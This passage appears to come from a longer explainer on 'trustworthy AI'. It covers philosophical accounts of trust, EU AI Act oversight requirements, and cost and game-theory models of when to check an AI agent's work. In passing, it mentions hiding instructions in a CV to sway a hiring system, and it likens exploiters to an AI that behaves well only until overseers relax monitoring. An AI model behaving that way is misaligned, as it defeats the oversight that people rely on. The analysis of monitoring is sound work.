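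Their distinction becomes less clear when an AI agent has to fill gaps in its own instructions. Suppose the director tells it to keep the suppliers paid, and one month there isn't enough money for all of them. The agent has to decide who waits, so it writes part of the policy as well as applying it. The director can take this decision back by writing a rule that small suppliers come first. Security can then stop outsiders from changing the rule, but it could equally protect a rule that put small suppliers last.

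## Is "trustworthy AI" about trust at all?

An invoice agent that always pays small suppliers last may be controllable, transparent and secure, but those suppliers are unlikely to call it trustworthy. Official descriptions of "trustworthy AI" list these three properties along with others, usually including fairness. Some philosophers object to the phrase because they think nobody can trust a machine, so no machine can be trustworthy. Some legal scholars object that European law uses "trustworthy" to mean that the level of risk is acceptable, which is different from trust.

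### Three official lists

An expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The group began with four principles. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) summarises them as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, openness about what a system does and why). The group then turned the principles into seven requirements, covering human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability.

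NIST, the US institute behind the zero trust guideline, published a list of its own in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). ISO/IEC's 2020 overview contains another. The lists place control, transparency and security differently:

| List | Control | Transparency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A separate requirement (human agency and oversight) | A separate requirement | Part of technical robustness and safety |
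| NIST framework | Not among the listed characteristics | Listed together with accountability | Listed together with resilience |
| ISO/IEC overview | A way to establish trust | A characteristic of trustworthiness and a way to establish trust | A characteristic of trustworthiness |

These lists describe AI systems and the organisations that run them, but include little about the people who are supposed to trust them. The EU group did define trust, as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, criticises the group for quoting this definition from an earlier paper without developing the idea.

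The "or" matters because a director who believes only good things about her agent but won't give it access to the bank account trusts it by the first part of the definition but not the second. Wood adds that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, doesn't explain what it means to trust an AI system either.

### Trustworthy in a verifiable way

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as meeting expectations in a verifiable way, and the EU group similarly wanted AI to be "demonstrably worthy of trust." According to the argument from residual uncertainty, trust applies only to what such demonstrations leave uncertain. A system that better meets the official definition might therefore seem to leave less room for trust.

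But verification rarely covers everything the trustor is counting on. Suppose an engineer verifies that the invoice agent refused 98 of 100 forged bills. Nobody can verify today what it will do with a forgery that arrives next month. The director didn't see the test, so she also has to trust the engineer's report. The result gives her a reason to trust the agent with next month's bills, but it doesn't remove the need for trust.

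Disagreement remains about whether qualities that nobody can verify can make someone trustworthy. A man can't easily check whether his oldest friend would stay loyal under pressure, and he might lose the friend if he hired someone to tempt him. Under the ISO/IEC definition, loyalty that nobody can check doesn't make the friend trustworthy, though for philosophers who follow Baier it may be the main thing that does. The ISO/IEC definition suits software better, because the director can test her agent as often as she likes without offending it.

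### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member of the EU's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument behind such objections:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has good will or keeps to its moral obligations towards the trustor.
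2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, an AI system such as the invoice agent is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because it has no will. A clerk who plans to steal from the company, by contrast, is untrustworthy because he has a will and it is a bad one.

The philosopher Mark Ryan gave a fuller version in 2020. As Durán and Pozzi explain it, he considers three accounts of trust, which give different reasons why you can count on a friend to keep your secret. On the affective account, she keeps it because she cares about you. On the normative account, you can expect it of her because she ought to keep it, and you can blame her if she doesn't. On the rational account, you judge that she is likely to keep it.

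Ryan thinks that AI systems fail the affective and normative accounts of trust because they don't care about anyone and nobody can sensibly blame them. They can meet the rational account, as a car can. He argues that this account describes only reliance, because it can't explain why people feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but only disappointed when a car won't start. He would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase.

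The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Castelfranchi and Falcone would reject the first, since they require willingness only of trustees that have minds. Zanotti and colleagues accept the second for current systems and consider artificial agents with full moral capacities conjectural. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strictly to define "trust". Ordinary usage can't settle that, since people say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist, as Zanotti and colleagues note.

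The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds a moral objection in a 2018 article that Durán and Pozzi discuss, writing that "AI is not a thing to be trusted." She fears that companies will escape liability for their software by blaming its supposed autonomy. In her view, people should use AI to make themselves and their institutions more trustworthy. The physicians Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that if people start to equate trust with accuracy, they may think less of doctors who care about their patients but can't match a machine's accuracy.

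Bryson's worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that trusting AI is a mistake. If a company's clerk pays the wrong supplier, the company may still owe the right one, however much it trusted the clerk. A law could treat an AI agent's mistakes the same way, whatever the company's director thought of the agent.

### Trust in the makers

If Ryan and Bryson are right, the director can ask the agent only to be reliable, controllable, transparent, secure and so on, and any trust goes to the firm that built it and the people who run it. The philosopher Margit Sutrop similarly thinks that people who talk about trust in AI are really talking about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

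Durán and Pozzi object that the makers of a system that learns can't always foresee what it will do. Suppose the firm tested the agent carefully, but the agent still pays a forged bill because of an oddity in its training that nobody could have expected. The director may think no less of the firm and still rely on the agent less. Sutrop can reply that the director has changed her mind about the agent's reliability. This seems right, but it means the director has to assess the agent as well as its makers.

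The philosopher Philip Nickel offers a compromise. In his account, people trust when they give something discretion over a matter they care about, predict that it will do what it should, and hold it to that standard. A doctor might let an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects the system to work as it should, but the designers have the moral duty to make sure it does, and she can blame them if it doesn't.

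Nickel's account fits the difference between telling the agent to make a specific payment and telling it to keep the suppliers paid. Only the second instruction gives the agent much discretion. Durán and Pozzi think he leaves unclear whether the doctor trusts the system or just its designers. She may trust both, as someone who follows a map may count on the map and on the people who drew it, but then Nickel needs to explain what trusting the system adds to relying on it.

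### The disputed extra factor

Philosophers disagree about which "extra factor" turns reliance into trust. Anyone who wants to defend the view that people can trust AI can look for a factor that machines have, or for one that depends only on the person who trusts.

Starke and colleagues take the first course by arguing that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency. Their example, borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is the Berlin key, which a resident can't remove from the lock without locking the door. The key has no beliefs or desires, but it plays a part in getting residents to lock up. If a key can be an agent in this weak sense, they argue, so can an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such an agent can meet the expectations that come with trust, because it is unclear how it could be responsible for anything. The argument may also be too broad. If a key's agency is enough, the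 director can trust her office lock in the same sense as her invoice agent, and few people who worry about trustworthy AI mean a kind of trust that also applies to locks.

Ferrario and colleagues locate what trust adds to reliance in the trustor. They say someone has "simple trust" in a system when she is willing to rely on it without monitoring it or looking for more information about what it can do. Nguyen similarly describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should become a different attitude just because the checks have stopped.

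Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, tests accounts of trust as reliance without monitoring on a well-known example of Baier's. The people of Königsberg supposedly told the time by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. Baier used the example to show that people can rely on someone without trusting him, because Kant wasn't walking for their benefit. But on the accounts Viehoff is testing, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped looking at their clocks. Viehoff also cites cases in which someone seems to trust a person and still monitor him. The two kinds of account therefore give opposite answers about the same people, and their defenders can't simply agree that each has found a different form of trust.

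Viehoff thinks people partly choose what their concepts cover, and should ask what they need the concept of trust to do. He argues that the choice of definition wouldn't matter much if everyone used the word the same way and knew it, but in practice they don't. He thinks critics of trust in AI overlook one drawback of a narrow definition, which is that if it rules out trusting a machine, it also rules out distrusting one.

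A director who says "I don't trust this agent" would then have to say something else. She could call the agent unreliable if it made random mistakes, but that word fits less well if it reliably paid certain suppliers early because the firm that built it took a commission from them. Ryan would probably recommend saying that she distrusts the firm. But she may not know whether the firm, a hacker or an accident of training caused the early payments, and she has good reason to be suspicious of the agent before she finds out.

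### A separate kind of trust

Zanotti and colleagues start from what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for. Their example is algorithms that detect skin cancer from images, often at least as well as doctors do in tests. Some of these algorithms perform significantly worse on dark skin. Their workings are also very hard to inspect, and if a diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. "Reliable" doesn't cover all these concerns, so Zanotti and colleagues want "trustworthy" to cover both reliability and ethical qualities.

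They therefore propose treating trust in AI and trust in people as two notions with a common core. In both, the trustor is vulnerable, and the trustee has to be reliable, but reliability alone is not enough. In their example of trust in a person, someone climbs an old ladder while a colleague called Jessie holds it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber some assurance, although Jessie might still get distracted. Fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to provide similar assurance about an AI system.

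The skin cancer example only partly supports them. An algorithm that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract can cover this without any new kind of trust. Responsibility is a better example, because even an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone would sometimes be wrong, and a patient could reasonably care whether anyone would answer for the mistake.

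The two cases also have less in common than they seem to. Jessie and the algorithm both need something besides reliability, but Jessie needs a commitment to the climber, while the algorithm needs fair results and someone to oversee it. Zanotti and colleagues show that regulators have a use for a word that means "reliable and ethically designed". It is less clear that this word should be "trustworthy", because people may hear it as a promise of something like Jessie's commitment.

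### Good reasons to distrust a certified system

Suppose independent agencies certify a program that predicts people's future illnesses, and a health insurer then uses it to raise premiums. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that customers may be right to distrust the program even if it passes every official check. The insurer earns more if the program overestimates their risk, and customers can't see enough of how it works to rule this out. They might also think that no machine should make such decisions.

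Distrust can be justified here even if the program doesn't overestimate anyone's risk, because the customers are responding sensibly to what they know. Better design wouldn't remove the insurer's financial interest. A patient might trust the same program if her own doctor used it to decide which tests to offer her.

Paaßen and colleagues think that people who write checklists for trustworthy AI tend not to ask whether people will trust a system that passes, or whether they should. They also suggest that trust and distrust can coexist, which fits Scharowski and colleagues' finding that the two behave like separate factors. The director might trust the invoice agent to match bills with orders but distrust it with anything marked "urgent".

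The customers' distrust is partly distrust of the insurer, which fits Bryson's view. But they also need to decide what to make of the score, and their suspicion of the insurer gives them a reason to doubt it. It is harder to say when distrust is healthy. Someone who refuses every medical algorithm because companies make money from them could lose the benefit of a good one.

### Handlers instead of users

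Wood also thinks a single rating of trustworthiness hides too much. He draws on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people connect with trust. The words fell into four groups, which Malle and Ullman sorted into performance trust (reliable and capable) and moral trust (sincere and ethical).

A change that increases one kind of trust can reduce another. In Wood's example, one weapon system finds and strikes enemy vehicles very reliably but ignores nearby civilians. Another sometimes holds its fire to protect them, so it strikes less reliably but may be more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission. Soldiers fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would find useless or even harmful.

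For high-stakes fields such as medicine and war, Wood proposes that people should at first treat autonomous and opaque AI systems somewhat like working dogs. The person in charge would be a "handler" instead of a "user". A search dog's handler doesn't understand its brain, but she trains with it, learns what it does well and what distracts it, and is responsible for how she uses it. This form of trust doesn't require the machine to take over anyone's responsibility, which was Bryson's main concern.

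Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and wants it only as a starting point. One difference is that a dog stays the same dog, while the firm could replace the invoice agent's underlying model overnight. A clerk who has spent a year learning how the agent behaves may then have to start again. A dog may also care about its handler, so the comparison could encourage the kind of false belief about machines that worries Ryan.

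### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* says that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer." The law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and high-risk systems face the strictest requirements short of a ban. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but a program that sorted applications for the clerk's job would be.

Three articles cover transparency, human oversight and security. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to turn them into technical detail:

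| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | Draft standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using it to interpret and use its output properly, with instructions on its abilities and limits | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it | prEN 18229-3 | Draft published; German public comment ended on 7 October 2026 |
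| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour | prEN 18282 (on cybersecurity) | Draft open for comment from 7 May 2026 |

For the program that sorts job applications, Article 13 might mean telling the personnel manager that it was tested on few applicants over 60. Under Article 14, she must be able to put a rejected applicant back on the list. Under the same article, overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system, which is a sensible aim given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. Under Article 15, an applicant shouldn't be able to get an interview by hiding instructions in a CV.

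Article 13 is mainly about informing the organisation that uses the program. Its requirements could therefore give the manager good reason to trust the program while applicants learn very little. Another article, however, entitles people affected by some decisions to an explanation.

None of the three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The Commission's Joint Research Centre originally expected the requirements to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in an annex to the law, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the 2026 changes largely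 cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time.

### Acceptable risk and trust

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Under Article 9 of the Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that it is uncertain whether the law will lead citizens to trust AI. People could still trust a system more or less than it deserves.

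The draft standards support this reading. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the part of prEN 18229 that deals with logging, defines harm, hazard and event, but neither trust nor trustworthiness. It takes its definition of a system "presenting a risk" from product safety law. Such a system could do harm to a degree beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable", but the definition doesn't specify who judges what is reasonable and acceptable.

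Suppose the program that sorts job applications wrongly rejects 1 in 200 qualified applicants, and its provider judges this risk acceptable because human recruiters make more mistakes. An applicant might agree and still not trust the program, because she suspects that the company chose it to keep out people who might join a union. Another applicant might trust a program whose risks nobody should accept, because he has never heard of its mistakes. Acceptability is a judgement about an amount of possible harm, and it leaves out much of what applicants believe about the program and the people behind it.

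A defender of the Act could reply that a law can't make people trust AI and shouldn't try. It can only make systems safer, so that people who do trust them are less likely to regret it. This is a good defence of the Act's requirements, but not of the Commission's claim that the Act ensures that Europeans can trust AI. The Commission could more accurately say that the Act limits the risks of AI.

### Who writes the standards

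CEN and CENELEC first planned a trustworthiness framework broader than the current prEN 18229, which has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes the original framework as an entry point to standards on seven aspects of trustworthiness, from accuracy to cybersecurity. A list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité still showed the transparency part as under development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the German comment period for the part on human oversight. So far, the EU has approved only one standard for the Act, on how companies manage quality, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported in October 2026.

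Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements unless authorities prove otherwise. An applicant who relies on the law to protect her from a bad program therefore also relies on the people who wrote the standard.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence*, says that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it does not guarantee protection against every attack. A system could follow the finished standard exactly and still be compromised by an attack that nobody had thought of.

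The process has also become faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the response to a draft is positive, the organisations will skip the usual final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A serious flaw that one commenter noticed could therefore remain in the first version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about who writes these standards and how.

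### When the properties conflict

Improving one property on a list sometimes weakens another. Suppose the company tells its suppliers that the invoice agent pays any bill under 500 euros that has a valid order number, without a human check. Honest suppliers learn to include the number, and 30 payments a month that used to be late now arrive on time. But forgers can read the rule too, and if they get four bills of 499 euros past the agent each month, the company loses almost 2,000 euros a month.

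The company can avoid some of this conflict, for example by telling suppliers to include an order number but keeping the 500-euro limit secret. Other conflicts are harder to avoid. A detailed log helps the director find mistakes, but it also contains more information for a thief to steal. If five employees can stop the agent instead of one, somebody is more likely to be available in an emergency, but an attacker who wants to disrupt the payments has five accounts to try. Zanotti and colleagues note that designers often have to trade a system's accuracy against how well people can explain its results.

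A list of properties doesn't settle these trade-offs. Whoever writes the list could give each property a weight, but the suppliers and the director would want different weights, since late payments hurt the suppliers and forged bills hurt the company. Even two people who agreed on the weights might need to trust the agent for different things. So someone with a complete list of the agent's properties still has to decide whether to trust the agent, and with what.

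### Handing the question to an auditor

An outside auditor can ease the conflict between openness and security. The company can show the auditor its 500-euro rule without publishing it, and the auditor can tell suppliers whether the rule treats them fairly. The suppliers then have to trust that she is competent to spot a bad rule and willing to report it. If the company pays her and can replace her, the suppliers have reason to wonder whether she would report it.

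Recent American policy also involves auditors. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so for the first month the public may have to trust the auditors' own judgement of what is good enough.

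Even a competent and honest auditor answers only the questions she is given. If she confirms that a health insurer's scoring program is accurate, secure and well documented, a customer can believe her report and still distrust what the insurer will do with his score.

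## When is it reasonable to stop checking an AI system?

An auditor can tell the finance director how often her invoice agent makes mistakes, but she still has to decide how much of its work to check. Some philosophers think that trusting an AI system means relying on it without checking, so the less she checks the work she relies on, the more she trusts the agent.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

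People often express trust by promising not to check, as when a manager tells a new employee that she won't be looking over his shoulder. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) points out that even Baier, whose account centres on good will, later wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits." The idea is also practical, because a researcher can count how often the director opens the payment log without having to decide whether the agent has a will.

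*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) describes "simple trust" as a willingness to rely on a system without checking it, which doesn't require believing that the system is reliable. Two examples of simple trust between people are a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel and a manager who doesn't have time to look into a new colleague before giving him a job.

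This definition also covers people who stop checking for reasons that have little to do with trust. The director might stop reading the log because she is lazy, or because head office has given her too much other work to read it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore add a second condition, the belief that the system is trustworthy. They call not checking combined with this belief "paradigmatic trust", and think it is what most people mean by "trust". Someone who stops checking without the belief has only a "deviant" form of trust, as does someone who has the belief but keeps checking. In their example of the second case, two co-workers from countries that fought a war judge each other trustworthy but can't stop checking.

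The only reason the lazy director is no longer a counterexample is that, under the revised account, not checking isn't enough for trust in the ordinary sense. It isn't necessary either, because the director who checks only for her auditors still trusts the system.

Loi and colleagues treat trust as a quantity that depends on how much a person plans to monitor and how much she expects to gain. The expected gain is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, *G* is what she would gain from success and *L* what she would lose from failure. In their example, a chief executive called Claire gives her employees a project that could earn $150,000 or lose $100,000. She thinks $65,000 of monitoring would give it an 86% chance of success, so her expected gain before paying for the monitoring is $115,000. She would trust her employees more if she expected the same gain with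 less monitoring, or a larger gain with the same monitoring.

This version still applies when checks are compulsory. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) describes a doctor whose hospital requires him to check a medical AI system. He can still come to trust it more if his confidence in it grows while the checks stay the same.

However, a good reason to stop checking is not always a reason to trust. Loi and colleagues imagine a worker who forgets or ignores every correction. His manager may stop checking his work and leave him to do simple tasks in his own imperfect way, because he is so untrustworthy that supervising him is a waste of time.

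### When a check pays for itself

The director can treat checking as a question of cost, whatever trust turns out to be. Suppose a check costs *c*, the agent gets a bill wrong with probability *q*, and a mistake costs the company *L*. If nobody checks, the company loses *qL* per bill on average. If the clerk checks, he catches and repairs a share *d* of the mistakes. The company then pays *c* for the check and still loses *q*(1 − *d*)*L* to the mistakes he doesn't fix. Checking is cheaper when

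*c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* < *qL*

which simplifies to

*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Say a check costs 10 euros, a mistake costs 1,000 euros and the clerk fixes 72% of mistakes, as in the earlier example. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 10 / (0.72 × 1,000), or about 1.4%. For the month's 2,000 bills, the results look like this:

| Agent's error rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Result of checking all 2,000 bills |
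|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 euros | The company gains 52,000 euros |
| 1.4% | About 10 euros | The company roughly breaks even |
| 1% | 7.20 euros | The company loses 5,600 euros |

So the director should have the bills checked at an error rate of 5% but not at 1%. Even at 1%, though, a check pays for itself on any bill where a mistake would cost more than about 1,390 euros.

If the clerk fixed only 39% of mistakes, as the programmers who reviewed a coding agent's work did, the break-even rate would rise to about 2.6%. The director should then check less, even though the agent has not improved. The rule only compares checking with not checking. If both are too expensive, she should take the task away from the agent.

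The same reasoning applies to Claire. Success is worth $250,000 more to her than failure, so spending $65,000 on monitoring is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 26 percentage points. If her employees would have had a better than 60% chance of success without it, she is spending too much.

To use the rule, the director needs to estimate the agent's error rate. If the agent got 1.4% of bills wrong and the clerk noticed 80% of its mistakes, the clerk would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes in 270 bills. At 100 bills a day, three days without finding a mistake would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below the break-even point, provided future bills are like these.

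### What an average error rate hides

A rare disaster can look affordable when its cost is averaged over every bill. Suppose one bill in 100,000 leads the agent to wrongly pay out 500,000 euros. A check prevents an average loss of 3.60 euros per bill from such mistakes, so by the rule a 10-euro check isn't worthwhile. But the company handles 24,000 bills a year, which gives it roughly a one-in-five chance of losing 500,000 euros each year. If that loss would bankrupt the company, the director needs something like Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on acceptable damage. A payment cap at the bank would probably enforce that limit more cheaply than 24,000 checks.

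Mistakes may also cluster. An agent that gets 20 of 2,000 bills wrong has an error rate of 1%, but all 20 mistakes might fall on the day after its vendor changed its software. Checking the whole month's bills would cost 20,000 euros and prevent losses of 14,400. Checking only that day's 100 bills would prevent the same losses for 1,000 euros. The director should therefore use the error rate she expects for the particular bill, given what she knows about that bill and any recent changes to the agent.

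A harder problem is that she learns the error rate by checking. If she stops because the rate is 1%, and a new kind of forgery then raises it to 5%, she will keep relying on the old figure. Checking every bill would now gain the company 52,000 euros a month, but she would not know to start again.

She can avoid much of this problem by having the clerk check a random sample. Checking 100 of the 2,000 bills costs 1,000 euros a month and, at an error rate of 1%, prevents losses of 720 euros, so staying informed costs her a net 280 euros a month. If the rate rose to 5%, the clerk would find about four mistakes in the sample instead of the usual one or none, and she would know to look further. By the simple rule, the sample is a waste of money at 1%, because the rule includes the savings from the mistakes the clerk fixes but not the value of what the director learns.

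### Trust in repeated games

Checking at random can also protect people against partners who would exploit their trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study when this works. In the model, 100 players meet in pairs and tend to copy others who earn more, so successful strategies tend to spread. Players also sometimes copy a worse strategy by chance or try a new one.

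Each pair plays 50 rounds on average, and in each round both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets *T* points and the cooperator gets *S*. Perret and colleagues varied *T* and *S* to cover three well-known games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *T* is above 1 and *S* is below 0, so in a single round a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, *T* is between 0 and 1 and *S* is below 0, so each player does best by matching the other. In the Snowdrift game, *T* is above 1 and *S* is above 0, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

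In most models of this kind, players learn for free what their partners did. Here they have to pay for each check, usually 0.25 points. They can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates and never checks |
| Always defect | Defects and never checks |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move, which requires a check every round |
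| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a lead of three cooperative moves, then cooperates and checks a random quarter of rounds. After catching a defection, goes back to tit-for-tat for good |
| Trust-based defection | Cooperates long enough to win a trusting partner's trust, then always defects |

The formulas show why trust can be worthwhile. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, a tit-for-tat player loses 12.5 points to checking, while a trusting player loses only about 3.7. An exploiter can take advantage of a trusting player until the next random check, which comes after about four rounds on average. Even if *T* is 2, the highest value in the model, the exploiter earns only about 10 points in the whole game, while two trusting players earn about 46 each.

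In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checks reduced a player's payoff moderately. When checks reduced it a lot, constant defection was the most common, but players still cooperated more than in a population without the two trust-based strategies. Trusting players were also common in the other two games, but they had little effect on cooperation there because players who always cooperate can do well in those games without checking.

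Trust helps more when players sometimes defect by accident. Between two tit-for-tat players, a single slip sets off retaliation. A trusting player often doesn't notice the slip, so both go on cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when players slipped in 2% to 3% of rounds. They also raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt when players made slips.

However, players can check too little. When trusting players checked 4% of rounds instead of 25%, cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One likely reason is that an exploiter could defect for about 21 of the 50 rounds before being caught.

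### Users and developers

When a firm sells an AI agent to a company, the company decides whether to use the agent, and the firm decides whether to spend money on making it safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models these choices as a ten-round game between a user and a developer.

In their main examples, a user gains 4 points per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 points when a user adopts its system, but safety costs it 0.5 and an unsafe system brings a penalty. The table gives average payoffs per round, calculated from their formulas for a penalty of 0.1 and a price of 0.5 per check:

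| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe / unsafe system | Developer's payoff, safe / unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 / −0.8 | 3.5 / 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 |
| Tit-for-tat: adopt, check every round and stay away while the system is unsafe | 3.5 / −0.58 | 3.5 / 0.39 |
| Trust: like tit-for-tat, but check only a quarter of rounds after three safe ones in a row | 3.76 / −0.58 | 3.5 / 0.39 |
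| Distrust: like tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row stay away and check only a quarter of rounds | 3.5 / −0.32 | 3.5 / 0.39 |

With such a small penalty, a developer earns more from an unsafe system if every user adopts it without checking. But users who check stop using it after one round, so the developer loses most of its income from them. If all users are willing to adopt a system at first, the developer earns more by making it safe when more than about 11% of them check.

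Each user prefers to leave this checking to others, because someone who never checks a safe system gets 4 points, while even a trusting user gets 3.76. Users therefore have a reason to stop checking when most developers are honest, and once enough users stop, developers have a reason to neglect safety.

This happened in simulations by Bashir and colleagues. With the same small penalty, a low checking cost led to safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, safety and vigilance rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, most users at first adopted systems without checking them, developers switched to unsafe ones, and users then stopped adopting them.

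The results also depended on how the simulated users and developers learned. When they learned by trial and error instead of copying each other, enough users kept checking to keep developers making safe systems at a cost of 1 per check, but not at a cost of 2. When everyone tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers made safe systems even at a cost of 2.

Bashir and colleagues also worked out which simple outcomes are stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance:

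- Everyone adopts safe systems. This is stable if the penalty is greater than the extra cost of safety.
- Nobody adopts, and developers make unsafe systems. This is stable if unsafe systems harm their users.
- Everyone adopts unsafe systems. This is stable if such systems still do users some good and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.

If unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is high, the first two outcomes are both stable, so a high penalty doesn't guarantee the good one. Bashir and colleagues conclude that society needs easy checks as well as strong penalties. Easy checks can help a population reach the good outcome, but how easy they are doesn't affect its stability, because by then no user is checking. The model applies the penalty to any unsafe system that users adopt. In reality, regulators or somebody else would have to find those systems.

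### Simulated players and real users

Both models show which strategies could spread if the payoffs were as described, but neither measures what people do. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which one player entrusted money to another and could pay to see what the other had done. People checked less when checking cost money and less in later rounds, behavior much like the trusting strategy.

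Real users are in a harder position than simulated ones. In the models, a check always reveals the truth, whereas human overseers miss many of an agent's mistakes. Simulated players can also copy whoever earns the most, but the director can't see how much other companies lose to their agents' mistakes.

The second model also leaves out a kind of betrayal that the first includes. Its developers make either safe or unsafe systems for the whole game, so they can't start out behaving well and then cut corners once users stop checking. A real firm can change its software at any time. Perret and colleagues compare their exploiters to an AI system that behaves well only until its developers relax their oversight.

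In both models, trust only means checking less. The models can help explain why someone might stop checking, but they can't distinguish a director who stopped because the agent had earned her confidence from one who stopped because she was bored.

### Relying too much and too little

Ferrario traces the idea of calibration, that trust should match what a system can do, to a 2004 article on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. He applies a related standard to people's behaviour, under which someone relies appropriately on an AI system if she follows it when it is right and her own judgement when it is wrong. Overreliance means acting on the system's mistakes, and underreliance means depending too much on oneself when the system could have helped.

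People rely on AI systems both too much and too little. Most of Anthropic's testers relied too much on its coding agent when they approved a dangerous command. Most of the people who couldn't adjust a statistical model's exam predictions relied on it too little, since it usually predicted better than they did.

But acting on an AI system's mistake doesn't always show bad judgement. At an error rate of 1%, a director who checks nothing will accept about 20 wrong payments a month. By Ferrario's definition, those are 20 cases of overreliance, yet checking every bill would have cost the company more than it saved. To judge whether people rely on AI too much, researchers also need to know how much it would have cost to find the mistakes.

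Encouraging people to trust AI more can reduce underreliance, but Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that it doesn't help with overreliance. To avoid overreliance, people have to recognise reasons not to rely on a particular result. Peters and Visser describe ways to reduce excessive trust, such as showing users a system's past failures or warning them when a mistake is likely.

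A good warning can reduce both problems at once. Suppose the agent marks 200 of the month's 2,000 bills as doubtful, and these include 15 of its 20 mistakes. The error rate is 7.5% among the marked bills and about 0.3% among the rest. If the clerk checks only the marked bills, the company pays 2,000 euros for checking and avoids losses of about 10,800. He should still check a few of the others at random, because a forger will try to write bills that the agent doesn't mark.
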